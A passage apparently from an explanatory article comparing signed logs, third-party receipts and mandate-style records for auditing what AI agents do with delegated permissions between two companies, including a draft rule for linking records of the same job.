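Of the three, only signed logs can show what an agent did with its permission. A company can start signing its own logs without anyone else's cooperation, but those logs give only its own version of events. Receipts from outside services are better evidence, but those services have to agree to produce them. A log can help stop a bad action only if someone checks it in time.

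A record modelled on mandates seems the best starting point for work between two companies, because their disputes are likely to be about the terms, the file or the approval, and only they have to adopt the format. They could still use access tokens to protect the file server, and use logs to investigate whether the vendor sent contracts elsewhere.

The companies would then need a way to show that these records concern the same job. A separate draft by Toraman defines a fixed rule for computing one value from an approval and the exact attempt to carry it out. Two parties with different record formats could each include that value in their records. The method works only if both describe the action identically. If one wrote "150 contracts" and the other listed 150 file names, they would get different values for the same job.
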